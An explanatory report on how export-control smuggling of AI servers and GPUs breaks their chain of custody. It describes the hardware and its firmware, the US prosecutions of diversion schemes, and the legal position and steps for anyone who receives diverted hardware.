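# Broken chain of custody in AI servers and GPUs that passed through export-control smuggling networks

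## Chain of custody and how smuggling breaks it

A machine's chain of custody is an unbroken, checkable record of who has held it, when, where and in what condition. For the servers that train and run AI models, the record normally starts at the factory and ends at the data centre that ordered them. Since 2022, the United States has restricted which of these servers may go to China, and prosecutors have charged a number of people with evading the restrictions by declaring a buyer in another country and then sending the machines on. Hardware is called diverted when it is sent to a destination or user other than the one declared, in breach of export controls. Diverted hardware may work well, but it lacks a true record of its history, so its holder can't tell from the paperwork whether someone swapped parts, altered the software inside the chips or added a device along the way.

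### What is in the server

Smugglers often move a whole server rather than loose chips. Its most valuable part is the baseboard, a circuit board that carries up to eight accelerators, or GPUs: processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. NVIDIA, the dominant designer of these chips, describes its HGX B200 baseboard as eight B200 GPUs with 180 GB of memory each, connected by fast links called NVLink and switch chips called NVSwitch. Around the baseboard sits a more ordinary computer. It has host processors, which start the machine, run the operating system and feed work to the GPUs, along with network cards, storage drives and power supplies. It also has a baseboard management controller, or BMC, a small separate computer through which an administrator can control the server remotely even when the server is off. (The name is a trap. The "baseboard" in BMC is the motherboard that holds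 the host processors, not the board with the GPUs.)

Many of these parts hold firmware, software stored in a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. Wiping the drives and reinstalling the operating system leaves most firmware untouched, which matters to anyone who takes on a machine with an unknown past. The *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists at least a dozen separately versioned items for NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers. The older *Version 1.1.0* release notes add the network controller and a management controller on the GPU tray, and NVIDIA also gives instructions for updating the storage drives' firmware.

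| Part | What it does | Firmware |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Remote control of the server | Its own, separate from the host's |
| Host processors | Start the machine, run the operating system | Boot firmware, in a chip on the motherboard |
| GPUs | The AI arithmetic | Yes |
| GPU baseboard | Carries and links the GPUs | In its NVSwitch chips, its management controller and a security chip |
| PCIe switches and retimers | Route and refresh signals between processors, GPUs and cards | Yes |
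| Programmable logic chips | Low-level board control, such as the order in which parts power up | Yes |
| Network cards | Connect the server to other machines | Yes |
| Storage drives | Hold data and the operating system | Yes |
| Power supplies | Convert mains power | Yes |

Like NVIDIA, Cisco lists separate firmware versions for the BMC, network adapter and drives of its UCS C880A M8 GPU server. Some newer designs add another computer, a data processing unit, which is a network card with its own processors. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on node configurations describes a server that pairs one with eight B300 GPUs.

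Technicians rewrite all this firmware as routine maintenance. By NVIDIA's timings, updating the BMC takes about 25 minutes and the whole GPU tray 12, and all the listed updates take a little over an hour and a half if run one after another. Workers in a repackaging warehouse have enough time to do this. The server may still reject firmware that its maker never signed, because the security chips in the list, which NVIDIA calls external roots of trust, are designed to block it.

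### Custody and provenance

The concept of chain of custody comes from the handling of evidence. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security guidance that US federal agencies follow, describes it as a process for tracking evidence from collection through analysis. Someone documents each person who handled the item, the date and time of each transfer, and the reason for it. *Chain of Custody and Critical Infrastructure Systems* (2023), a guide from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, extends the process to equipment. It defines a break as a period in which control of the asset is uncertain and nobody can account for, or confirm, what people did to it.

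Provenance is a broader term than chain of custody. NIST's *provenance* entry defines it as the "chronology of the origin, development, ownership, location, and changes" of a system or component. The entry also includes an older definition, under which provenance means the records of possession and change. In an honest supply chain the two definitions mean much the same thing, but a smuggled server's records differ from its actual history.

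Custody is what ties them together. Boyens, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Practices for Systems and Organizations*, call it "fundamental to provenance" and add that it helps in verifying a component's integrity. Their guidance, also known as SP 800-161, builds on a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Four of the controls bear directly on a server with a doubtful past:

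- SR-4 covers provenance. An organisation documents and maintains a valid history for the systems it selects. Optional extras include serial numbers or radio tags for tracking, checks that a delivered item is genuine and unaltered, and "pedigree", which means validating an item's internal composition and history from evidence such as the maker's component inventory and firmware fingerprints.
- SR-9 covers tamper resistance and detection. The organisation runs a programme against reverse engineering, modification and substitution, and Boyens and colleagues want it to cover critical components at the least.
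- SR-10 covers inspection, whether at random, at intervals or on a warning sign. NIST counts changes in packaging, or in the company selling the part, as warning signs. Boyens and colleagues recommend inspecting before first use and periodically afterwards.
- SR-11 covers authenticity: a policy for detecting counterfeit parts, training for staff, scanning, and reporting whatever turns up. Boyens and colleagues advise using authorised suppliers wherever possible.

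Much of this depends on the buyer being able to write terms into a contract and the manufacturer being willing to help. For instance, NIST says the original manufacturer may be able to replace a suspect item or trace where an altered one came from, but a buyer who arranged the smuggling can hardly ask for that help. The buyer can still use the inspections in SR-10 and the technical checks in SR-4. A server that arrives in a plain box from an unfamiliar seller already shows two of SR-10's warning signs.

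### Why an inspection doesn't replace the record

Paperwork matters even when the holder can open the server and look, because inspection can find a change but can't show that there is none. A clean result covers only the changes that the inspector looked for and had the tools to see. CISA says that once an unvalidated organisation or a bad actor has had the asset, the available information may not be enough to prove that nobody compromised it. It suggests considering replacement if the owner can't re-establish integrity.

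A server's custody record determines how suspicious an inspector should be before the inspection begins. Suppose an inspection catches a share *d* of real modifications and never raises a false alarm. A clean result then multiplies the odds of a modification by (1 − *d*). To illustrate with invented figures, if *d* is 0.9, a clean result reduces the odds from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 for a server with a good record, and from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 for a server with a broken one. After passing the same inspection, the server with the broken record is still about a hundred times more likely to have been modified. In practice, *d* is the least certain of these numbers, because a capable adversary would choose modifications that inspectors tend to miss.

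The record also shows the inspector who had the opportunity to tamper with the hardware and for how long, which narrows down where to look. It does not prove the hardware's integrity, however. An accurate log can list a dishonest custodian, and it does not cover a fault that someone introduced at the factory before the log began.

### Export licensing and the third country

US law requires a licence from the Commerce Department to export advanced AI chips to certain destinations. *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Justice Department press release of March 2026, describes a requirement that covers advanced accelerators and the servers containing them. It applies both to export to China or Hong Kong and to "reexport", meaning shipment there from another foreign country. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling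 scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*, the Commerce Department requires no licence to ship this type of server to Malaysia or Singapore. An exporter who declares a customer in Kuala Lumpur therefore files no application, and no licensing officer reviews the sale in advance. The onward shipment to China does need a licence, but it starts abroad, and the manufacturer knows about it only if the customer tells the truth about who will use the machines. The rules also change. In late 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip in China in return for 25% of the revenue, although the Los Angeles Times describes exports as still heavily restricted. Whether a given shipment broke the law therefore depends on the chip and the date as well as the route.

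### Lost records and falsified ones

Paperwork for used equipment is often missing because a company went bankrupt, a warehouse threw out its delivery notes, or a broker never kept records. These gaps usually have nothing to do with what happened to the machine. The surviving papers are still useful, and a phone call to a former owner may fill in the rest.

A diversion network has to supply a false chain-of-custody record. A truthful record would name China, and a missing one would hold up the sale because the manufacturer's compliance staff want to know who the end user is. The network may also have to maintain the deception after delivery, in case someone asks to see the machines. In the scheme that the Justice Department announced in March 2026, prosecutors allege that false end-user documents were used for the orders, unmarked boxes for shipping the servers onward, and dummy servers (non-working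 replicas) with serial-number stickers for deceiving inspectors. These are allegations, but any network using the same route would face the same pressure to deceive at each of those points.

For whoever receives the hardware, a falsified record is worse than a lost one because it looks complete, so even a careful reader who checks for gaps will find none and trust it. The errors also concern the two facts that matter most, who had the machine and where it was, and the people who could correct them have strong reasons not to. Even the serial number becomes doubtful, since it links the record to the machine only if nobody has moved the labels.

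None of this makes tampering likely. Smugglers falsify papers to hide a destination, and they are paid to deliver servers that work. The March 2026 allegations concern documents, packaging and labels, and the Justice Department doesn't claim that anyone altered the electronics. But the evidence that would normally settle whether anyone tampered with the servers came from people who were trying to deceive its readers.

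### Who ends up with the hardware

A knowing buyer either arranged the diversion or bought the hardware knowing it had been diverted. This buyer isn't fooled by the papers and may know parts of the real route, but has the most legal exposure and the least chance of help from the manufacturer, and depends on the honesty of brokers whose business involves lying.

A machine may have changed hands several times since it was smuggled, so a later buyer who doesn't know its history may hold a genuine invoice from a real reseller that depends on a false one from an earlier sale. This buyer can approach the manufacturer openly and loses little by doing so early, but nothing prompts them to do it.

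Customers who rent computing time are only loosely receivers, since they never take possession of the machine, but they are included here because their data and models pass through it. They can't open the case or read the chips directly, so they have to rely on what the operator tells them and on attestation, which is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running.

An authority that seizes the hardware can demand bank records and search phones, which private holders can't do. The server's true history may survive there. Prosecutors in the March 2026 case, for example, describe encrypted messages about quantities and about delivery locations in China. Unlike private holders, the authority must also treat the server as evidence, so it needs its own custody log, in NIST's original sense, from the moment of seizure. CISA warns that a broken chain may make a system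 inadmissible in court. Switching the machine on to test it, or updating its firmware to make it safe, could destroy evidence that an investigator needs.

### Four questions

All of them face the same questions, though not with equal urgency. Before any technical work, they need to know whether they may legally hold the hardware, because someone in possession of diverted goods may have legal duties that limit what they can do with them, including testing. A renter needs to know whether the operator may hold it.

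To answer *Is it the item named?*, an inspector checks whether the server and each GPU in it are the model and the individual unit that the labels and papers describe. This has to come before any search for alterations, because the inspector can only find them by comparing the machine with a good example of the same model. Checking an H100's firmware against the published values for an H200 would produce a mismatch even if nobody had altered the firmware.

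The question *Has anyone changed it?* covers swapped parts, added devices and altered firmware. It is the one question a receiver can never answer completely, because some changes would escape every available test. The receiver can still rule out particular changes, some with high confidence.

Because of this remaining risk, *What may I run on it?* has to be answered separately. A server that nobody should trust with a secret model or patient records might be fine for public data on an isolated network. The holder has to decide how much harm a missed modification could do in each use, and two people with identical machines can reach different decisions.

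## What happened to the hardware in the prosecuted schemes

US prosecutors have described several smuggling schemes in enough detail to trace the hardware from one holder to the next, but most of those details are still allegations. Two of the men discussed here have pleaded guilty: Ting-Wei Sun, in a case about servers made by Super Micro Computer, and Alan Hao Hsu, in an investigation the government called Operation Gatekeeper. Their pleas make the outlines of those two schemes more certain, but they don't confirm every figure or what prosecutors say other people did.

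### The Super Micro servers

Super Micro Computer, which also writes its name as Supermicro, is a Californian company that builds servers around NVIDIA's GPUs. Prosecutors left it unnamed in the indictment that a Manhattan court unsealed in March 2026. Supermicro, in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), confirmed that the case concerned three people associated with it and said that it was not a defendant itself. The three are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who then sat on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". By the Justice Department's account, the servers travelled like this:

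1. Supermicro assembled many of them in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan.
2. Supermicro then delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia, "Company-1" in the indictment, which had ordered them as if for its own use.
3. Company-1 hired a shipping and logistics firm, which repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went on to customers in China, who dealt with the defendants through brokers.

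Company-1 was what investigators call a pass-through company, a firm that buys as if it were the end user and then hands the goods on. Supermicro's records may well be accurate up to the delivery to Company-1, since the servers did go there, but the claim that they would stay was false. Any account of what happened next would have to come from the logistics firm, the brokers and the Chinese customers, none of whom had much reason to keep careful records. Prosecutors allege that the logistics firm repacked the servers, but not that anyone opened the machines. They also don't say how long the servers were at the logistics firm or who could get at them there.

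Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, but the Justice Department gives a figure for actual diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went to China. It does not give a count of the servers. If an eight-GPU server of this kind costs $300,000 to $500,000 (a rough assumption), the spring shipments come to between 1,000 and 1,700 servers, and the total purchases to between 5,000 and 8,000. By that estimate, the "hundreds of servers" cited by an FBI official in the same press release looks too low.

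Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, describes the manufacturer's compliance staff placing holds on shipments and starting audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly worked with Company-1's executives to manage access during the audits, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases so that Company-1 would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. According to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*, prosecutors say one auditor was elsewhere entertaining himself when he should have been on site.

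Prosecutors say that when Supermicro audited Company-1's stock in August 2025, the defendants showed the auditors thousands of dummy servers in place of machines that had already left for China. Some of the same dummies appeared again in December 2025, when the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the exporter declared them to be. According to The Indian Express, the indictment also alleges that Sun made false statements to the Commerce officer during that visit.

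#### Whose labels?

Surveillance cameras recorded the preparations for the December visit. According to the Justice Department, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer "to remove and affix labels and serial number stickers" on the server boxes and on the dummies, then packed the dummies in Supermicro's boxes. This description doesn't specify where the stickers came from, and press accounts differ. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that workers took serial numbers off the real servers. Patel (2026), *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that they peeled them off shipping documents. The Next Web describes heat guns instead of a hair dryer.

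The Tom's Hardware account is hard to reconcile with the timing, at least for the filmed session, because the real servers were already in China by then. The labels seem more likely to have come from the original cartons. The logistics firm had moved the servers into unmarked boxes, so Supermicro's boxes could have stayed behind with their labels on, and Sun and the broker evidently had some of those boxes for the dummies. This is an inference, and prosecutors don't allege it.

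Whether the stickers came off the machines or the cartons matters to whoever ends up with one of the servers. If they came off the machines, each server now has either a replacement serial label or none. If they came off the cartons, the machines may still have their own labels, and the same serial number has been in two countries at once, on a working server in China and on a replica in a warehouse.

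The inspection files could also mislead later owners. If the August 2025 audit had recorded a server's serial number as present, the manufacturer would tell an owner who asked that the server was in a box in Southeast Asia that month. It may instead have been running in a Chinese data centre, under administrators nobody can identify.

Tom's Hardware also reports that the buyer was a company in Thailand and that the servers went to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Alibaba denies receiving any banned NVIDIA hardware, and the Justice Department's release doesn't name the buyer or its customers.

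#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Patel's article gives that date, and Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, had reported the plea by 10 October. A November date is a mistake that may come from a web forum that reposted Patel's article on 12 November. Sun admitted four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the United States, conspiracy to defraud the government, and a count concerning obstruction of justice that the March announcement had not included. Tom's Hardware gives his sentencing date as 8 September 2027.

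His guilty plea establishes the diversion and his own part in it, but it doesn't settle anything against the other two. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court. Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* that Liaw's trial had moved to March 2027 after his lawyer told the court in June that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro. Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars* gave the now outdated trial date of 2 November 2026, which the site was still printing in October.

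Supermicro announced in August 2026 that an investigation led by its board had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also dismissed some staff in sales, technical support and business development. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, reports that an internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged smuggling was already under way. She doesn't say whether any of the 11 were sales to Company-1. If any were, reviewers with access to the manufacturer's own files missed the diversion, and a later buyer working from invoices would find it harder to detect.

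### Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu, a Houston-area businessman, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 GPUs. The hardware started inside the United States, and much of it travelled as loose baseboards. This case also gives the clearest view of what buyers do when they lose track of their goods.

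Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, when it began buying GPUs while operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. The US attorney, quoted in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), said that the company had "virtually no assets or resources". More than $50 million arrived by wire from China to pay for the purchases.

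#### The first two orders

The Wire China, a news magazine, reconstructed the orders from court papers. In October 2024 Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. On 12 November Hsu travelled to North Carolina and inspected the goods. A logistics company then collected them from Lenovo's distribution centre, drove them to New York and flew them to Hong Kong via Singapore. The shipping papers described them as "Computer Servers".

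The hardware was bare GPU baseboards, which can't run on their own, so someone at the destination had to supply the rest of each server. The board and the other parts of such a server have separate histories, and Lenovo's sales record covers only the board. At $180,000 each, or $22,500 per GPU if each carried the full eight, the boards are also the parts most worth moving from one machine to another.

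The second order was for 300 baseboards, carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, at $55.6 million. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. A Hong Kong logistics company called Fortune Global wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025, and two days later Hsu sent Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Agents of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, stopped the first 32 baseboards in Atlanta on 24 February. Covering Katy News reports 32 "chips", but The Wire China reports 32 boards.

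Lenovo told The Wire China that this was an ordinary domestic sale to a customer who had falsified its identity, paperwork and assurances. Nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked its customer more carefully. The question is fair, because the customer had no trading history and was ordering millions of dollars' worth of AI hardware. Either way, Lenovo's custody records list the real seller and product but a false end user for both orders.

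#### SANDKYAN

After Atlanta, Hsu turned to a group of warehouses around New York. Prosecutors allege that workers there opened incoming shipments and relabelled NVIDIA's hardware with the name "SANDKYAN", a company that doesn't exist. Fanyue Gong, a former IBM engineer who ran an IT business in New York, is accused of directing them. He allegedly used a Chinese-language group chat with 20 to 30 members to tell workers which warehouse to go to and what to cover up.

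The Department of Justice alleges that workers removed the NVIDIA labels, while The Wire China describes them covering NVIDIA's barcodes and labels with new ones. This small difference might matter to a receiver, because covered originals may survive underneath. The workers may have done both at different times.

Investigators found five shipments that had passed through the warehouses in this way. The network labeled the goods as "adapters" in the paperwork and exported them to Canada, and they probably went on to China from there. In two instances the pallets came from a vendor in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu. The Wire China notes that the court papers point to other participants whom prosecutors haven't charged.

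Workers who put new labels on bare baseboards had more direct access to the hardware than the handling prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case would give, because someone who moves a closed server between cartons touches only its case. Prosecutors allege no changes beyond the labels, but a worker could also have tampered with the circuit boards, and the record of who was present is a chat log.

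#### The ransom

In early May 2025 someone told federal agents about pallets of China-bound NVIDIA GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later BIS sent an undercover agent to look around and talk to the workers. Covering Katy News dates the visit to 12 May and reports that the agent saw relabelling in progress. The day after the visit, agents quietly took away the goods, worth more than $30 million, and the network concluded that someone had stolen them.

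On 20 May a person affiliated with Fortune Global contacted the undercover agent and offered $1 million for the hardware's return, but wanted a team to inspect it first. The agents went along with the story.

Prosecutors say Benlin Yuan organised the team. He was co-chief executive of Asiacom Americas, a data-centre installation company in Virginia. Its Beijing parent's clients include Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. At least four of his employees took part. In a group chat, Yuan discussed the recovery with two senior people at the parent company and with representatives of Fortune Global and Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics firm that seems to control Fortune Global. One of the Beijing employees described Fortune Global as a "best friend" of the company. According to the Department of Justice, Yuan also agreed to tell the inspectors not to say that the goods were bound for China.

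The team arrived on 27 May at a warehouse that BIS controlled. Agents watched on cameras as the inspectors opened the SANDKYAN boxes and compared the contents with photographs showing NVIDIA labels. The inspectors were satisfied, and soon afterwards an affiliate wired the $1 million to a bank account that the government also controlled. The smugglers came back the next day with three semi-trucks to collect the goods, and the agents detained everything.

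The hardware had spent two weeks with people the buyers believed were thieves. The buyers still wanted it, and they inspected it only visually before paying. Comparing a board with a photograph can show that it is the right kind of board and perhaps, if the photograph is sharp enough to read a serial number, the same one. It can't show whether anyone has rewritten the firmware, and in The Wire China's account nobody switched anything on. The agents could have changed a good deal in those two weeks without the inspectors noticing, although there is no suggestion that they did.

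The episode shows that a known gap in custody, with apparent criminals holding the goods, didn't stop the purchase. The buyers may still have cared about the boards' condition. The ransom was about 3% of what the goods were worth, so paying it made sense even for a buyer who expected to throw some boards away. They may also have planned to test everything in China, since a baseboard won't run without a server around it and is hard to test in a warehouse. Had the agents let the trucks go, the boards would have arrived with a two-week gap in their history that no shipping document mentioned, and later buyers would have had no reason to ask about it.

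#### Outcomes

The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026, with a maximum of ten years in prison. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty and were facing a jury trial in Houston as of early 2026, according to The Wire China. Gong is charged with conspiracy to smuggle goods out of the country. Yuan is charged with conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the licensing rules, and faces up to 20 years in prison.

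Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of hardware and paid about $53 million. Covering Katy News reports a prosecutors' estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. Separately, the Department of Justice says the operation as a whole seized over $50 million in NVIDIA hardware and cash. In its December 2025 announcement, the department did not specify what would happen to the seized GPUs. Government property logs should document their custody well since the seizure, but the record of the months before it consists of chat messages and false labels.

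### Four other cases

Prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 over a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which did no real estate business. They allege that the group used the company to buy GPUs and sent 400 A100s, an older NVIDIA model, to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments before they left, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other of 50 separate H200s. A receiver might typically meet this mix of whole machines and loose GPUs, and the host machines for the loose GPUs will have come from somewhere else.

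A second server indictment followed the Super Micro one within days in March 2026. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that the accused are two US citizens, apparently executives at IT resellers, and a Hong Kong national. They allegedly began conspiring in mid-2023 to obtain servers from a Californian hardware company and send them to China through Thailand. CRN thinks the company is probably Super Micro. The two indictments are easy to confuse because "Company-1" refers to the manufacturer in this one and to the buyer in the case against Liaw.

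On 1 October 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer in California's San Gabriel Valley. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) accuses him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with false paperwork and through third countries. An FBI official said Lui allegedly sold to the Chinese government itself, which went further than prosecutors' claims in the other cases. Lui hasn't had a trial.

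Prosecutors outside the United States have also begun to bring cases. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought an indictment over servers with NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, a newer model than any in the Super Micro charges. Tom's Hardware reports nine defendants. Taiwanese investigators have also been looking into Super Micro's sales, and in July they detained four of its employees for questioning, Gerut reports. Taiwan's involvement could matter to a receiver because the Super Micro servers passed through the manufacturer's facilities there, and local investigators may recover shipping records that American investigators can't reach.

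### Reports of servers taken apart

The most invasive handling described so far appears in press reports, not in these charges. In December 2025 the technology news site *The Information*, citing unnamed sources, reported that smugglers had installed servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, in data centres outside China. According to the report, after inspectors had seen the servers in place, workers took them apart and shipped the pieces to China, where the AI company DeepSeek used them. NVIDIA said it had seen nothing to substantiate the report and, according to Gizmodo, called such stories "far-fetched". In early 2026 Reuters quoted an anonymous US official who thought DeepSeek might have trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which would be consistent with the report but would not confirm that servers were dismantled.

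An NVIDIA spokesperson also told The Wire China that building data centres out of smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. The economic claim is hard to reconcile with buyers wiring more than $50 million to a shell company in Texas. On the technical claim, the Gatekeeper case shows at least that there is a market for baseboards without servers, so someone in China was confident they could assemble the rest.

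If the reports are right, the record is wrong about more than the address. When a server is dismantled, its baseboard, motherboard and drives may travel in different boxes and be reassembled in different combinations. The serial number on the case would then identify only the case, and the manufacturer's parts list would not match what was inside. An inspector couldn't tell from the mismatch alone whether someone had swapped the parts for convenience or maliciously.

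### How much hardware this is

Nobody has a good count of the AI chips smuggled into China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The report was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

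The later charges help somewhat in assessing the low end of the range. At the rough server prices used above and eight GPUs per server, the $510 million from spring 2025 comes to 8,000 to 14,000 GPUs. If prosecutors are right, one network moved about as many chips in a few weeks as the bottom of the range allows for all of the previous year. Company-1's total purchases over two years would be 40,000 to 67,000 GPUs. Gatekeeper was much smaller, with about 7,000 GPUs sought, of which an unknown share arrived.

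Lennart Heim, an independent AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that schemes of Gatekeeper's size probably couldn't supply the clusters of 100,000 or more GPUs that companies use to train leading models. He thought chips in smaller quantities might be going to research institutions or to military users, who tend to run simulations on smaller clusters. NVIDIA disputes the claim about military users and says China has enough domestic chips for that purpose. If Heim is right about the research institutions, some of the hardware belongs to institutions with modest security teams and little leverage over their suppliers.

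### What prosecutors have not alleged

In its announcements of the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases, the Justice Department does not allege that anyone altered firmware, swapped working parts inside a machine or added a device. The summaries of the court papers by Nonproarchive and The Wire China don't mention any such tampering either. The physical acts in the two cases are repacking, relabelling and staging replicas. The defendants built the dummy servers to show inspectors in place of whole machines, and no customer is thought to have received one.

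The lack of any mention of firmware tampering in these cases is only weak evidence that none occurred. Prosecutors in an export case have to prove where the goods went and who lied about it. The condition of the firmware is irrelevant to both, so they had little reason to examine it, or to write about it if they did. Most of the Super Micro servers were also in China, beyond their reach. Agents had the New Jersey GPUs in their possession and could have tested them, but nobody has published any such test. The charges describe only commercial motives.

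The added devices that reporters have described came from US authorities, who hid location trackers in some shipments of AI hardware, according to an August 2025 Reuters report.

### The cases compared

Apart from the pleas by Sun and Hsu, the entries below are allegations.

| Case | Hardware | Known handling | False record | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 GPUs; about $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted in spring 2025 | Logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes | End-user papers, leases, dummy servers with serial stickers | Sun pleaded guilty, October 2026; Liaw pleaded not guilty, trial March 2027; Chang has not appeared |
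| Operation Gatekeeper | H100 and H200 GPUs, many on loose baseboards; at least $160 million exported or attempted | Warehouse workers opened shipments and relabelled the goods; agents held one batch for two weeks before the buyers' inspection | End users, "SANDKYAN" labels, "adapters" on shipping papers | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty, October 2025; Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Shipped through Malaysia and Thailand | A property company in name only as buyer | Four people charged, November 2025 |
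| Second server indictment | Servers from a Californian maker | Route through Thailand | Thailand given as the destination | Three people charged, March 2026 |
| Earthmade Computer | Servers worth more than $300 million | Shipped through third countries | False paperwork | Lui arrested, October 2026 |
| Keelung, Taiwan | Servers with B300 GPUs | No details in the reports cited here | No details in the reports cited here | Nine people indicted, August 2026 |

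## Establishing the legal position and the custody record

US export rules can make it a violation to use, move or even store hardware that someone else smuggled, so a receiver has to establish the legal position before opening a box. The next step is to establish the custody record, which both lawyers and inspectors will need.

### General Prohibition Ten

BIS enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which contain ten general prohibitions. Under the tenth, set out in BIS's *General prohibitions and determination of applicability*, a person may not sell, transfer, finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use, loan, dispose of, transport or service an item "with knowledge" that somebody has exported it unlawfully or is about to. No licence exception applies. A parallel provision in BIS's *Enforcement and Protective Measures* also prohibits negotiating to facilitate any of these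 acts.

The list covers almost everything a buyer could do with the servers after learning they were smuggled. The buyer can't run them, sell them, ship them back to the broker or throw them away, and leaving them in a locked room counts as storing them. The prohibition also applies to non-US parties. Rebuilding the hardware doesn't avoid it, because a foreign-made chip that is subject to the regulations stays subject to them inside a foreign-made server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

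The legal position then depends on what counts as knowledge. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025), an article on enforcement trends, quotes BIS's definition, which includes "an awareness of a high probability" as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. In July 2025 an exporter of chip-design tools agreed to a $140 million resolution over exports to China, and the BIS part depended on what the company had reason to know. The article calls this an escalation in how BIS uses the definition.

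A missing month in the paperwork probably doesn't establish knowledge by itself, since honest companies lose records too, but it is harder to explain away when the goods also came in plain cartons from a seller founded last year. Failing to ask about such signs doesn't protect a firm. BIS calls this "self-blinding" in its guidance to exporters and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. It also warns that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's, so a warehouse worker who notices a second label under the first needs someone to report it to.

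BIS can also supply the knowledge by publishing a list. In 2022 it listed aircraft connected with Russia and Belarus, and International Trade Insights links that list to General Prohibition Ten. Anyone who serviced a listed aircraft afterwards would have struggled to claim ignorance. A published list of diverted servers would put their holders in the same position.

Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose civil penalties and cut off a company's access to US exports. Goods seized under the export laws are subject to forfeiture, so a buyer who didn't know about the violation may still lose the servers, even though buying them didn't break this prohibition.

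### What an unwitting buyer should do

This buyer is in danger if it learns of a problem and carries on. It should leave the machines off, suspend any resale or move, and hold outstanding payments until a lawyer has reviewed them. It should keep the cartons, pallets, straps, seals and labels, along with the emails and invoices, and photograph all of it before anyone opens a box. Nobody should peel off a label to see what is underneath. The buyer should also start a log of who enters the room that same day.

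The lawyer needs to know both US export law and local law, which may differ a good deal. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore's prime minister says his country doesn't enforce other countries' export controls but does act against businesses that use Singapore to get around them.

Keeping the goods safe seems to conflict with the ban on storing them, but any person may notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement of a violation and ask permission to do things the prohibition would otherwise bar. The request has to describe the items, the parties and the activities, including the end use. A buyer who wants to inspect the servers, or switch them on for testing, should specifically request permission to do so. Anyone sending the goods back to the United States only has to notify BIS, not get its permission. The provision gives no grace period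 between discovering the violation and receiving an answer, which is a good reason to write early.

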